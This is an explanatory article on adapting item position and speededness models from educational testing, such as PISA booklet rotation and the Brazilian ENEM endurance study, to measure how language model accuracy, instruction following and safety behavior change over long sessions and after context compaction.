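# Measuring how AI model behavior changes over long sessions with item position models

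## What it means for behavior to change with position in a session

Item position models are statistical models from educational testing that estimate how much harder or easier a question becomes when it comes later in a test, separately from the question's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. A long session with a language model resembles a very long test. A conversation can run to a hundred turns, and a model working as an agent (calling tools, reading the results, choosing the next step) can spend hours on one job. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, accuracy and recall get worse as the text in front of a model grows. The page calls this "context rot" but gives no figures. Psychometricians (the statisticians of testing) have long had tools for questions like how large the effect is and which kinds of behavior it affects.

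### How a session fills up

A language model keeps nothing between requests, which OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, a program resends the earlier messages along with each new one. By turn 40, the model's input includes 39 earlier exchanges, with its own replies among them. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same as at turn 1. So if its behavior has changed systematically, the cause is in its input.

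A session is one continuous run of this kind, in which earlier turns, tool results or files carry forward. The transcript is the record of a session. The context window is the maximum amount of text that a single request can involve, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Nearly everything counts toward it, including the developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions, every message and tool result, and the reply being generated, along with any reasoning that precedes it. Anthropic gives its newer models a window of 1 million tokens and its other models 200,000. Models also differ in whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the window, so two models at turn 40 of the same conversation may have inputs of quite different lengths.

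Agents fill the context window faster than people chatting do because each pass through the loop adds a tool call and its output. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that successful agent runs averaged 19.4 rounds and 8,800 tokens for software repairs, 30.4 rounds and 35,300 tokens for web research, and 58.5 rounds and 122,800 tokens for office-style work with files and tools. These figures are for single tasks, so a session that strings many of them together will eventually reach the window's limit.

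What happens when the context window fills up depends on the software. The provider may reject the request, or the reply may break off, which is more like a student running out of time than one getting worse. Some chat programs drop the oldest messages. Increasingly, programs use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, say this usually happens when the window is 70 to 90% full.

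Compaction loses information. Chen and colleagues took tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer. The summaries may not account for the whole loss, because an agent that has solved a task three times can still fail the fourth time, and the agent got no more actions than the successful run had left at that point. Still, the drop is large enough that anyone studying long sessions needs to know whether and when compaction took place.

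Compaction also makes the word "late" ambiguous. After a compaction, the number of turns keeps rising, but the number of tokens in the model's context falls sharply. An item (one scored unit of behavior, such as a question or a task) might be the fiftieth in its session and still have only a fairly short input before it. Position therefore always needs a unit, whether items, turns or tokens.

### Why most benchmarks start every task afresh

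Most evaluations don't measure how behavior changes over a session. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant practice as running a model once on a fixed benchmark and reporting its accuracy. Agent evaluation is similar. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that most agent benchmarks report success rates and that fewer vary task length in a controlled way. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that most evaluations score each session without reference to earlier ones.

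There are decent reasons to give each task its own session. The order of the tasks can't affect the score, and a laboratory can run thousands of them in parallel or repeat one without replaying the earlier ones. The results also fit in a simple table, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call the response matrix. It has a row for each model and a column for each item, and each cell records how the model did on that item. Their matrix for the coding benchmark SWE-bench has 134 rows and 500 columns. Averaging along a row gives the model's accuracy score. The table doesn't record when in a session the model met each item, and it doesn't need to if every session is fresh.

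### The Rasch model

Item response theory is the branch of test statistics that explains each answer by properties of the test taker and properties of the item. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 73% chance of success means odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So a model whose ability lies 1 logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right. With ability and difficulty equal the chance is 50%, and with ability 1 logit below it is 27%. (Some authors turn the sign around. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each item an easiness, which it adds to the model's ability, and the predictions come out the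 same.)

The equation uses logarithms because percentage points mislead near the top and bottom of the scale. Suppose that presenting an item late lowers the model's chance of getting it right by half a logit. An item that the model would otherwise get right 50% of the time falls to 38%, but one at 95% falls only to 92%. A 12-point drop on one benchmark and a 3-point drop on another can therefore be the same effect. Position models add a term for position to this equation, also in logits.

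Truong and Koyejo also argue that anyone who reports mean accuracy as the main result is already assuming the Rasch model, whether or not they have checked that it fits. Under that model, the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability that the answers contain, so knowing *which* items the test taker got right adds nothing. This is no longer true under richer models, such as those in which some items separate strong from weak test takers better than others.

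The statistical model assumes local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are known, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. If an AI model has a 73% chance of getting each of two items right, it gets both right 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and its chance on the second is still 73% after it gets the first right. When ability is unknown, a right answer does help predict the next one, but under this assumption that is only because it is evidence that the AI model is strong.

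When each task runs in a fresh session, nothing the model wrote for one task reaches the next, which removes the most obvious link between answers. In a long session, earlier answers become part of the later input, so a bug that an agent writes at turn 5 can make a test fail at turn 9, and sound work can make the next task easier. This carry-over breaks local independence, and Truong and colleagues warn that estimates of ability become biased when one response directly influences another. If instead every item gets harder by the same amount at each step, whatever the model answered before, the change is a plain position effect. Adding position to the equation accounts for it, and the answers remain independent.

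### What an average can hide

Suppose three models each work through the same 20 tasks in one session and average 70% accuracy. The first falls steadily from 90% to 50%, the second stays at 70%, and the third rises from 50% to 90% as it builds up context about the code it is working on. The average doesn't show these differences, which matter when choosing a model for long jobs.

Averaging across tasks can hide opposite trends in real data too. Chen and colleagues compacted some runs a quarter of the way through, some halfway and some at three quarters. As compaction came later, success fell from 52.9% to 42.6% to 34.6% for web research but rose from 64.0% to 72.7% to 86.1% for coding. This is apparently because much of a coding agent's progress is already saved in the files it has edited, while a research agent's findings exist mostly in the conversation. The plain mean of the two tasks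 is 58%, 58% and 60%, which shows almost no trend.

A position effect is a change in the chance of success on the *same* item because it comes later in the session. A single transcript with a fixed order can't establish one. If the last five tasks fail, the model's performance may have declined, or those tasks may have been harder than the earlier ones.

### Position in a session and other kinds of position

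Much of the writing on language models and "position" is about something other than position in a session. The best-known finding concerns where a needed fact lies inside one long input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%, and at its lowest was below the 56.1% the model scored with no documents.

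That result mostly no longer holds, at least for large models on inputs of this size. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 documents. In English the U shape remained but was shallow, with a gap between the best and worst placement of 6.8 percentage points for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

The same researchers tested the effect of option order in multiple-choice questions by making the correct answer A across a whole benchmark, then B, then C, then D. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by as much as 56.9 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, and by up to 20.8 in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

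Both experiments ask each question separately and vary the position of material within the item, so neither measures how the model would do on its fortieth question in a session. An instruction that a user gives at turn 1 is near the end of the input at first, but each further turn adds more text after it. Trouble using facts in the middle of the input is therefore one possible mechanism for a position effect over a session. A model without that trouble might still get worse for other reasons, such as its own earlier mistakes.

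A model can also change between versions over months. Truong and colleagues placed four 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 on an item response scale for safety. Estimated ability rose from −0.63 in January to 0.99 in June, then dropped to 0.02 in November. If those units are Rasch logits, the November version would pass about half the time on a test item that the June version passed 73% of the time. Evaluators need to catch a decline like that, but it came with an update to the model, whereas drift over a session is any systematic change in behavior while the weights stay the same. Truong and colleagues, however, use "drift" only for change between sessions and call change during a session "within-session change." They also note that psychometricians have formally modeled position effects in human tests, but that order effects in language models have been documented and rarely modeled.

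### Accuracy, instruction following and safety behavior

Three outcomes can change over a session, and one can change without the others. Accuracy is the most like a school test score, because a checker marks each answer or completed task right or wrong.

Instruction following concerns rules meant to hold for the rest of the session. The test sessions in *CTXAgent* (2026) show how to turn such a rule into items. The script gives a standing order among ordinary tasks, such as ending every reply with a line containing a certain code, and a simple pattern match checks each later reply. The harder sessions run to 35 or 36 turns, so one rule can yield dozens of scored items at known positions. The script also tests memory by having the agent print a random number from a file and then deleting the file, so the agent can answer a later question about the number only from the conversation.

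Safety behavior covers requests that a model should refuse and actions it should not take. A scorer can mark these yes or no, which is all the Rasch formula requires, but the marks are harder to interpret. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their framework because the correct response depends on context and values. In a long session, the right answer to a question about lethal doses may depend on whether the user spent the previous thirty turns planning a hospital training course or talking about a hated relative. If the model's answer changes, that may be good judgment. Safety items therefore need to be worded so that the right answer is the same at turn 1 and turn 50, and not every item in use meets that condition.

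Drift can also be an improvement, because earlier turns in a session can act as solved examples. In the multiple-choice experiments of Li and colleagues, putting five solved examples before the question raised the accuracy of most models that answered without reasoning first. Accuracy can also stay about the same. Semenov and Dorofeev ran an agent through 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens and found no measurable loss of accuracy compared with giving each task its own session. However, they tested only one session, and their software kept deleting old material to hold the active text near 80,000 tokens, so even after dozens of tasks the agent never had a very long history to read.

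## How item position models work and what they found in human tests

The Rasch model gives each item one difficulty, regardless of where it appears in the test. Item position models add a position term, so an item's difficulty can vary with its position.

### Adding position to the equation

One of the older tools for this is the linear logistic test model, which the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973. It builds up an item's difficulty from the item's features. In a subtraction test, having to borrow might add 0.8 logits of difficulty and a third digit another 0.3. Researchers who study order effects treat position as one more feature. Each position gets its own shift, which is the same for every item and every test taker:

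logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty + shift at that position

The shift at the first position is zero by definition, so "difficulty" means an item's difficulty at the start of the test. If the shift at the fourth position is −0.5, every item is half a logit harder there than it would be at the start.

This version assumes nothing about the shape of the change. The price is that a test with 50 positions has 49 shifts to estimate, each from a thin slice of the data. If the change is roughly steady, one number can replace them all:

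logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty + slope × (position − 1)

Suppose a test taker's ability is 1 logit above an item's difficulty and the slope is −0.02 logits per item position. If the item comes first, the chance of a right answer is 73%. If it comes 25 places later, half the advantage is gone and the chance is 62%. After 50 places the whole advantage is gone and the chance is 50%, a drop of 23 percentage points, although the change from one question to the next is far too small to notice.

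### Why the order has to vary

Nobody can estimate that slope from a test that everyone takes in the same order. Suppose test takers with an ability of 0 get the question at position 51 right half the time. Its difficulty could be 0, with no position effect, or it could be −1, which is fairly easy, with a slope of −0.02 that cancels the advantage by position 51. Both explanations predict 50%, and testing more people wouldn't distinguish them because everyone sees the question at the same position. The same problem applies to the whole test. If the slope is steeper by any amount *c* and each item is easier by *c* × (position − 1), every prediction stays the same.

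Debeer, Buchholz and colleagues (2014), in *Student, school, and country differences in sustained test-taking effort*, give two ways to separate an item's difficulty from the effect of its position. Either the difficulties are already known from another source, or different people take the same items in different orders.

The best-known example of varied orders is PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. No student could sit through all of its questions, so each gets one of several booklets at random. In the 2000 round, average scores differed between booklets by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. According to Frey and Bernhardt (2012), in *On the importance of using balanced booklet designs in PISA*, the likeliest reason was that most groups of questions did worse the later they came. From 2003 PISA used a rotated design. The 2006 version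 had 13 clusters of questions and 13 booklets of four clusters each. Every cluster appeared once in each of the four positions, and every pair of clusters shared exactly one booklet. These are the four booklets containing the first science cluster, S1 (M stands for mathematics and R for reading):

| Booklet | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **S1** | S2 | S4 | S7 |
| 9 | M2 | **S1** | S3 | R2 |
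| 12 | R1 | M1 | **S1** | S5 |
| 10 | M3 | M4 | S6 | **S1** |

Students get their booklets at random, so the four groups who answer S1 should be equally able on average. If the fourth group does worse on it than the first, a difference in the questions can't explain the gap, because both groups answered the same ones.

Frey and Bernhardt also tested the effect of an unbalanced design. They took the answers of 39,573 German students from 2006, removed the two booklets that ended with a reading cluster, and ran the official scoring again. Average reading performance rose by about six points on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. They had picked those booklets to make the effect large, so six points is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The change was also uneven, which is more worrying because subtracting the same number from everyone wouldn't correct it. The gap between girls and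 boys changed by different amounts in different German states, and students from immigrant families scored significantly higher under the unbalanced design.

Rotation has limits too. It spreads the position effect evenly over the clusters without removing it, so every country's average still includes the loss from the later positions. It also doesn't separate position from carry-over. In the table, S1 in second place always follows M2, so comparing it with S1 in first place also compares students who have just done that mathematics with students who haven't. These carry-over effects should partly cancel over 13 clusters, but they may not cancel completely. Rotation also takes more work, as Frey and Bernhardt note that four booklets would have been enough to present the same questions without the balance.

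### Slopes that differ between items

So far every item has had the same slope. The next step is to give each its own:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty + slope of this item × (position − 1)

This needs more data, because each item has to appear at several positions often enough to estimate its own line. The effect of position can differ greatly between items. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, a review of how the two kinds of test overlap, describes an analysis by the psychometrician Anthony Albano of more than 5,000 people taking the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Depending on the item, the change in the share of correct answers when it came late ranged from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 3.

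Position effects also vary by school subject. In the German data from PISA 2006, Nagy (2018) found the strongest effects in reading and the weakest in mathematics. The average slope for a test that mixes subjects therefore depends on the share of items from each.

### Slopes that differ between people

If everyone lost the same amount, position effects would matter little for ranking people who had taken the same booklet. Debeer and Janssen (2013), in *Modeling Item-Position Effects Within an IRT Framework*, set out a general version of the model in which the slope can vary from person to person:

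logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty + (average slope + personal deviation) × (position − 1)

The personal deviation is called persistence. Someone with high persistence declines less than average, or even improves. Statisticians call the term in brackets a random slope. The model assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, along with the correlation between persistence and ability. It does this instead of fitting a separate line to each person, which would mostly capture luck when each person gives only a few dozen answers. Debeer and Janssen used simulated data to check how an unmodeled position effect distorts a Rasch analysis, and then applied their framework to a French listening test and to PISA 2006. In the PISA data, the random linear slope fitted best of the versions they compared.

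Even a fixed question order gives some information about persistence. Every student gets the same hard questions late in the test, so if one student's accuracy drops much more than another's, the difficulty of those questions can't explain the difference. But the late questions may cover a topic that student never learned, in which case the larger drop reflects a gap in knowledge rather than poor persistence.

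In a 2012 study, Hartig and Buchholz fitted this model to PISA 2006 science test data from ten of the 57 participating countries. According to Debeer and colleagues, performance declined significantly during the test in all ten countries, and the decline was larger in countries with lower scores. Ability and persistence were almost uncorrelated in the high-scoring countries but negatively correlated in the low-scoring ones, where more able students tended to decline more.

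Debeer and colleagues then ran the model on the 2009 reading test for all 65 countries, with 467,819 students. They measured position in clusters of questions, each taking about half an hour. In every country, students did worse on questions placed later in the test. Moving a question one cluster later made it harder by an average of 0.17 standard deviations of reading ability. For an average student and an average question, that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 46%, and moving the question from the first cluster to the last lowers it to about 38%. The decline per cluster was smallest in Finland (0.09) and largest in Greece (0.28), where the same move from first to last would lower the chance by nearly 20 percentage points.

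Persistence had a standard deviation of about 0.19 across students on the same scale, slightly more than the average decline, so about a fifth of students held steady or improved as the test went on. Two students who start level but differ by one standard deviation in persistence are more than half a standard deviation of ability apart by the fourth cluster. Strong readers were no more persistent than weak ones, with an average correlation of −0.03. Schools accounted for about 36% of the variance in reading ability but only 10% of the variance in persistence, so fading depends mostly on the students themselves, or at least on factors that vary within a school.

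As in science, lower-scoring countries had steeper declines (the correlation was moderate, at 0.36). The steeper declines could be a cause of the lower scores, rather than a result of weaker students tiring sooner, because a PISA score averages performance over all four positions. Scoring rules also affect the slope. Debeer and colleagues counted skipped questions as wrong and dropped the ones that students never reached, so the decline looks steeper when students skip more as the test goes on.

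### Curves and discrimination

A linear position effect is a simplifying assumption. Suppose the test taker from the earlier example still loses one logit over 50 positions, but the loss grows with the square of the distance from the start. Halfway through, the chance of success is 68% instead of 62%, and three quarters of the loss comes in the second half. A study that fitted a line to only the first 25 positions and extended it would badly underestimate the loss by position 50.

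In PISA a line does fairly well. Hartig and Buchholz found that it accounted for more than 87% of the variation in the percentage of correct answers across positions, although with only four positions there isn't much room for anything more elaborate. Trendtel and Robitzsch (2018), in *Modeling item position effects with a Bayesian item response model*, allowed for curves on the item side while keeping each person's deviation linear, and applied the model to reading data from six countries in the 2009, 2012 and 2015 rounds. In a later paper, *A Bayesian item response model for examining item position effects* (2021), they let the personal part bend as well. Using the PISA 2000 reading data, they concluded that the assumption of linear change does not hold in general. (A performance that holds steady and then collapses is a different case again, and has its own models.)

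Position can also change how *informative* an item is. Many item response models multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by a number called discrimination:

logit P(correct) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

With discrimination at 1, a student 1 logit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a student 1 logit below succeeds 27% of the time. If discrimination drops to 0.7 late in the test, those figures become 67% and 33%. The average is still 50%, so a plot of average accuracy against position wouldn't show the change, even though a right answer is now weaker evidence that the student is good.

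Nagy, Nagengast and colleagues (2018), in *Item position effects in a reading comprehension test*, modeled changes in difficulty and discrimination together. Difficulty gradually rose over the test and discrimination gradually fell, so later answers were worse on average and also a noisier measure of reading. It is therefore harder to make a test more precise simply by adding questions.

### Tests with no decline, or the opposite one

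People don't always do worse as a test goes on, despite the consistent declines in PISA. Christiansen and Janssen examined the European Survey on Language Competences, which tests schoolchildren in foreign languages, and found position effects in listening but not in reading. Many listening items were easier when they came later in the test. Practice is a plausible explanation, since students get used to the voices and the format. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* cites several studies that also attribute position effects in reasoning tests to learning. The items in such tests closely resemble each other, so working out one can help with the next.

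Sideridis, Hamed and Jaffari (2023), in *The item position effects in international examinations*, compared five forms of a Saudi teacher licensing test that had the same items in different orders. Overall, about 11% of their statistical tests for position effects were significant before they corrected for the number of tests, and none were afterward. But when they analyzed men and women separately, 47.6% of the tests showed effects even after correction.

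Item position can affect response time without a detectable effect on accuracy. *A Unified Framework for Jointly modelling Response Times and Item Position Effects* (Bacci, Fabbricatore and Iannario, 2026) applied a joint model of correctness and response time to ten items from an online statistics test taken by 308 psychology students in Naples. The software shuffled the questions for each student and didn't let students go back. Adding position to the correctness part of the model didn't improve the fit, whether all items shared one slope or each had its own. But the logarithm of response time fell by 0.03 per position, so students spent about 3% less time on a question for each place later it appeared, and about a quarter less if it appeared ten places later. With 308 students, a small decline in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The students may have sped up because they were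 warming up, so the shorter times don't necessarily mean that the quality of their work fell.

### The Brazilian entrance exam

PISA has no consequences for the students who take it, so perhaps they stop trying. Brazil's national entrance exam, the ENEM, is a better place to look for declines among motivated students because it largely determines which universities they can attend. It has 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay, and takes ten hours over two consecutive days, with no scheduled breaks.

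The exam also provides a natural experiment. To prevent copying, the exam authority randomly gives each student one of four booklets each day, all with the same questions but in a different order within each subject. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, analyzed the answers of about 15 million high school students who took the exam between 2009 and 2016. For one science question, 40.8% of students answered correctly when it was at position 46 in the gray booklet, and 29.9% did when it was at position 87 in the blue booklet, a slope of about −0.012 logits per position.

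Most questions changed less. Reyes compared each question only with itself at other positions and found that the share of correct answers fell by an average of 0.08 percentage points per position, or 7.2 points over a day of 90 questions. That is a substantial drop, since the average student answered only 34.3% of questions correctly. The raw share of correct answers fell by 21.4 points over a day, but about two-thirds of that was because the later questions were harder. If every booklet had used the same order, Reyes could not have separated the effect of difficulty from that of position.

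The 7.2-point figure for the full day involves some extrapolation. The subjects always came in the same order, so a question could move only within its own block of 45, and the figure extends the slope from those moves over 90 positions. When Reyes plotted performance through the day after adjusting for difficulty, the decline looked close to linear, at about 5 points. Running out of time does not seem to be the main cause, since very few students left answers blank and performance was already falling in the first half of each day.

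Reyes then estimated a slope for every student, and called it cognitive endurance. This is harder, because each student sees only one booklet and never meets the same question twice. The solution was to take the difficulties from elsewhere. Reyes worked out, mostly from people who had already left school, how many would answer each question correctly if it came first in the exam. A separate regression for each student then explained right and wrong answers by that difficulty and by position. The intercept measured how well the student would do while fresh, and the slope measured endurance. (Reyes worked in percentage points throughout, not logits.)

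On average, students lost 5.8 points over a day by this method, but endurance varied widely. Its standard deviation, after removing chance variation, was 8.8 points, compared with 13.2 for ability. The individual estimates are noisy. Endurance on the first day correlated only 0.14 with endurance on the second, and the correlation was 0.30 for students who retook the exam a year later. The corresponding correlations for ability were 0.61 and 0.77. Reyes considers the endurance measure reliable enough for economic research, and with samples this large it probably is, but it is too noisy for judging individual students.

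The slopes predict college enrollment and later wages. Reyes linked 1.9 million students from the 2009 and 2010 exams to university and employment records, and compared students with the same estimated ability and similar backgrounds. Those with endurance one standard deviation higher were 2.9 percentage points more likely to enter college the following year, compared with an overall rate of 24.4%. Six to nine years after the exam, they earned 5.4% more per hour, about a third of the 15.4% difference associated with one standard deviation of ability. The wage premium for endurance was among the highest in jobs where a lapse of attention can have serious consequences, such as operating a chemical plant or working in aviation.

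Measurement error could bias this comparison because a student's intercept and slope are estimated from the same answers. A few unlucky mistakes early in the exam make the starting level look too low and the endurance too high. Among students with equal *estimated* ability, those with better slopes therefore tend to have higher true ability, and they would earn more even if endurance had no effect on wages. Reyes checked this with instrumental variables, a method for correcting measurement error, and the wage premium for endurance grew to about 70% of the premium for ability. Noise is therefore unlikely to have created the result. The method can't rule out that students whose performance drops late in an exam also differ in other ways that affect wages, such as their health or how much they care about exams and careers.

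Some of the slopes may also reflect things other than fatigue. If a student is weak in the second subject, their performance drops halfway through the day, however alert they are. Students who work through the paper backwards appear to improve. Students who guess at every question score at chance throughout, so they appear not to tire. Reyes repeated the analysis with slopes estimated separately by subject, and again without the most extreme students, and got similar results.

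### Effort, fatigue or part of the ability

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the slope these models measure. Debeer and colleagues interpret it as a change in effort. They argue that students have no personal stake in PISA, and that in computer-based tests, where software can record very fast guesses, how late a question comes is one of the best predictors of such guessing. They grant that tiredness could produce the same pattern.

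Reyes argues that low motivation is a less likely explanation for the decline when a university place is at stake, and points to mental fatigue. The raw results are consistent with fatigue, since accuracy was about 30% at the end of the first day and about 45% at the start of the second. But the questions and subjects also changed overnight, and sleep can restore motivation as well as attention. Reyes also accepts that the individual slopes probably reflect motivation and grit as well as the ability to concentrate.

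Direct attempts to separate the two have had mixed results. In a 2016 study, Weirich and colleagues tracked the decline in students' effort during a test and controlled for it. The position effect shrank but didn't disappear. In the reading test that Nagy and colleagues studied, students' slopes were related both to how fast they could decode words, which is a skill, and to how much they enjoyed reading, which is closer to a motive. When Frey and Bernhardt removed the booklets that put reading last from their German data, the link between students' self-reported effort and their reading scores became stronger. If poor effort were the main reason for worse late answers, we would expect the link to weaken. But a single rating of effort after the test is a crude measure, so this is only weak evidence against effort as the sole explanation.

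There is a separate dispute about whether the slope should count toward the score, which more data on its causes won't resolve. Debeer and colleagues think it shouldn't. A reading test should measure reading, and persistence is nearly uncorrelated with reading ability, so letting it affect the score makes the score less valid. The reply is that much of the reading people do for a job or a degree also lasts for hours. If a test is supposed to measure how well someone can use a skill in real life, then sustaining that skill for two hours is arguably part of it. On that view, reading ability and persistence can be nearly uncorrelated and still both belong in the score.

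Adjusting scores for item position requires a choice about how to define ability. As *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* explains, models that make this adjustment usually define ability as performance at the first position and extrapolate back to it from later answers. A country's average then depends on which position model the analyst chose.

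Endurance can be valuable and still get too much weight in a score, because that weight depends on the exam's length, which nobody chose with endurance in mind. Employers apparently pay for endurance, so Reyes's wage results seem to favor keeping it in the score. But Reyes also calculated that halving the length of the Brazilian exam, which would give endurance less weight, would shrink the score gap between richer and poorer students by 26 to 29%, because poorer students had lower endurance than richer students of equal ability. Scores from the shorter exam would also predict later outcomes better, by up to 95%.

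## Models of running out of time or effort

A position slope spreads a decline over the whole test. That may fit a student who tires gradually, but not one who works normally for 40 questions, notices that three minutes remain and marks the last ten at random. Psychometricians use the term "speededness" for the extent to which limited time affects the answers.

Suppose students would normally get each question in a 50-question test right 75% of the time, but a fifth of them start guessing at question 41, with a 25% chance of being right. Average accuracy on the last ten questions drops to 65%, so a Rasch analysis makes those questions look about half a logit harder than they are. Only the students who guess get worse, and only from question 41, but a model with a single slope would show a small decline for everyone from the second question on. A model with random slopes would identify roughly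 the right students but would still place part of their decline in the first 40 questions.

For decades, test makers mostly looked for speededness by counting blanks. According to a history in *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices*, edited by Margolis and Feinberg (2020), a rule of thumb from 1956 counts a test as unspeeded if everyone reaches at least three quarters of the questions and 80% of people reach them all. The rule's author admitted the cutoffs were arbitrary. A bigger problem is that when wrong answers carry no penalty, sensible students who are short of time fill in every remaining question, so almost nobody leaves a blank and the test passes the check however tight the time limit.

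### Unreached and omitted questions

An analyst still has to decide whether to count blanks as wrong or ignore them. Unreached items are the run of blanks at the end of a test, and omitted items are blanks with answers after them. Suppose a student who could solve 70 of 100 questions leaves 20 blank. If the student couldn't solve any of those 20, counting them as wrong gives the correct score of 70%, while ignoring them gives 70 out of 80, or 88%. But if time ran out before 20 questions of ordinary difficulty, the student will have solved about 56 of the other 80, so ignoring the blanks gives the correct 70% and counting them as wrong gives 56%.

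One approach is to add a second equation, for whether the student answers at all. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, recommends a version called the Mislevy-Wu model. In words, it is:

logit P(gives an answer) = response propensity − item's tendency to be left blank + bonus if the student would get it right

Response propensity is a trait of the student, like ability, and the two can be correlated. If the bonus is zero, a blank is evidence of the student's propensity to answer, but it gives no further evidence of whether they could have solved that question. If the bonus is very large, everyone who can solve a question answers it, so a blank means the same as a wrong answer. The data can help us estimate how large the bonus is between these extremes.

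How blanks are treated matters even when they are fairly rare. In Robitzsch's simulations with 10% of answers missing, counting blanks as wrong underestimated average ability by 0.14 standard deviations when the true bonus was zero. Assuming a zero bonus overestimated it by 0.15 when only unsolved questions were left blank. In the PISA 2018 mathematics data from 45 countries, counting blanks as wrong fitted better than a zero bonus in most countries, and the flexible model also fitted better than a zero bonus. Robitzsch also argues, independently of fit, that if blanks aren't penalized, a country can raise its score by having its students skip the questions they find hard.

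Other psychometricians reply that counting blanks as wrong mixes up ability with test-taking habits. As a compromise, PISA stopped counting unreached questions as wrong in 2015 and instead uses each student's share of them as a predictor when it estimates abilities.

Rose, von Davier and Nagengast (2016) argue in *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models* that unreached items also need different statistics from omitted ones. A student who stops at question 43 also leaves question 44 blank, so the later blanks aren't separate evidence. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?*, a study of time limits and the gender gap in mathematics, codes every attempted question as 1, the first unreached one as 0 and everything after it as missing, so each student contributes at most one stop.

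### A sudden switch to guessing

The HYBRID model looks for students who keep filling in answers but have stopped trying to solve the questions. In the version that Yamamoto and Everson (1997) set out in *Modeling the Effects of Test Length and Test Time on Parameter Estimation*, each student follows an ordinary item response model up to some question and guesses from then on:

before the switch: logit P(correct) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

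after the switch: P(correct) = guessing rate

Each possible switch point defines a group of students, and students who never switch form one more group. The analysis estimates each group's size and each student's probability of belonging to it.

In the 50-question example, suppose a student gets only two of the last ten questions right. That pattern of answers is 729 times more likely if the student was guessing (25% accuracy) than if they were working normally (75% accuracy). With four right, the ratio drops to 9, and with five right, the pattern is equally likely either way. Guessing is hard to detect with this method when a student's normal accuracy is close to chance, because switching to guessing would hardly change the results.

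Yamamoto (1995), in *Estimating the Effects of Test Length and Test Time on Parameter Estimation*, applied the model to an experimental form of the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. By the time they had completed 80% of the test, nearly 20% of test takers had stopped giving answers that reflected their ability. This happened to more people with a limit of 50 minutes than with 55 or 60, as we would expect if shortage of time was the cause. The difference between 55 and 60 minutes was small.

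### Two groups of test takers

Students in a hurry don't always guess. They may read too fast or skip the check at the end, and still do better than chance. In 2002 Bolt, Cohen and Wollack proposed a model that allows for this by sorting students into two groups:

unspeeded group: logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty

speeded group: logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty − penalty for this item

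The penalty is zero for early items, and each late item has its own positive penalty. If a student's ability is 1 logit above an item's difficulty, a penalty of 1.5 logits lowers the chance of success from 73% to 38%. The analysis infers the groups from the answers, so students don't have to be labeled in advance. The early items put the groups on a common scale.

This model is useful for correcting difficulty estimates, since the unspeeded group shows how hard the late questions are for people who have time for them. It is less useful for describing individuals. *A Speeded Item Response Model with Gradual Process Change* (Goegebeur, De Boeck and colleagues, 2008) points out that the model has everyone in the speeded group start to do worse at the same question, which is unlikely. The paper also doubts that students switch directly from normal work to pure guessing, as the HYBRID model assumes.

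### A personal onset and rate of decline

Their own model gives each student an onset point, where the trouble starts, and a rate, which controls how fast it gets worse:

P(correct) = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × P(can solve it) × P(still trying)

Up to the onset point, P(still trying) is 1. After it,

P(still trying) = [1 − (position ÷ test length − onset)]^rate

The onset is given as a fraction of the test, so 0.5 means halfway through. Students guess if they try a question and can't solve it, or if they have stopped trying. A rate of zero means no decline, and an extremely high rate gives the HYBRID model's sudden switch.

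Take a test of 50 equally hard questions with five options each, so that the guessing rate is 0.2, and two students who can each solve 73% of them. Both have a rate of 3, but one has an onset of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Their chances of a right answer are:

| Question | Onset at 0.5 | Onset at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 78% |
| 35 | 50% | 78% |
| 45 | 33% | 78% |
| 50 | 27% | 63% |

Without speededness, each student would answer about 39 questions correctly on average. Early onset lowers that number by about 8, and late onset by 0.5. The rate also matters. If it were 1 instead of 3, the student with early onset would still have a 49% chance of answering the last question correctly.

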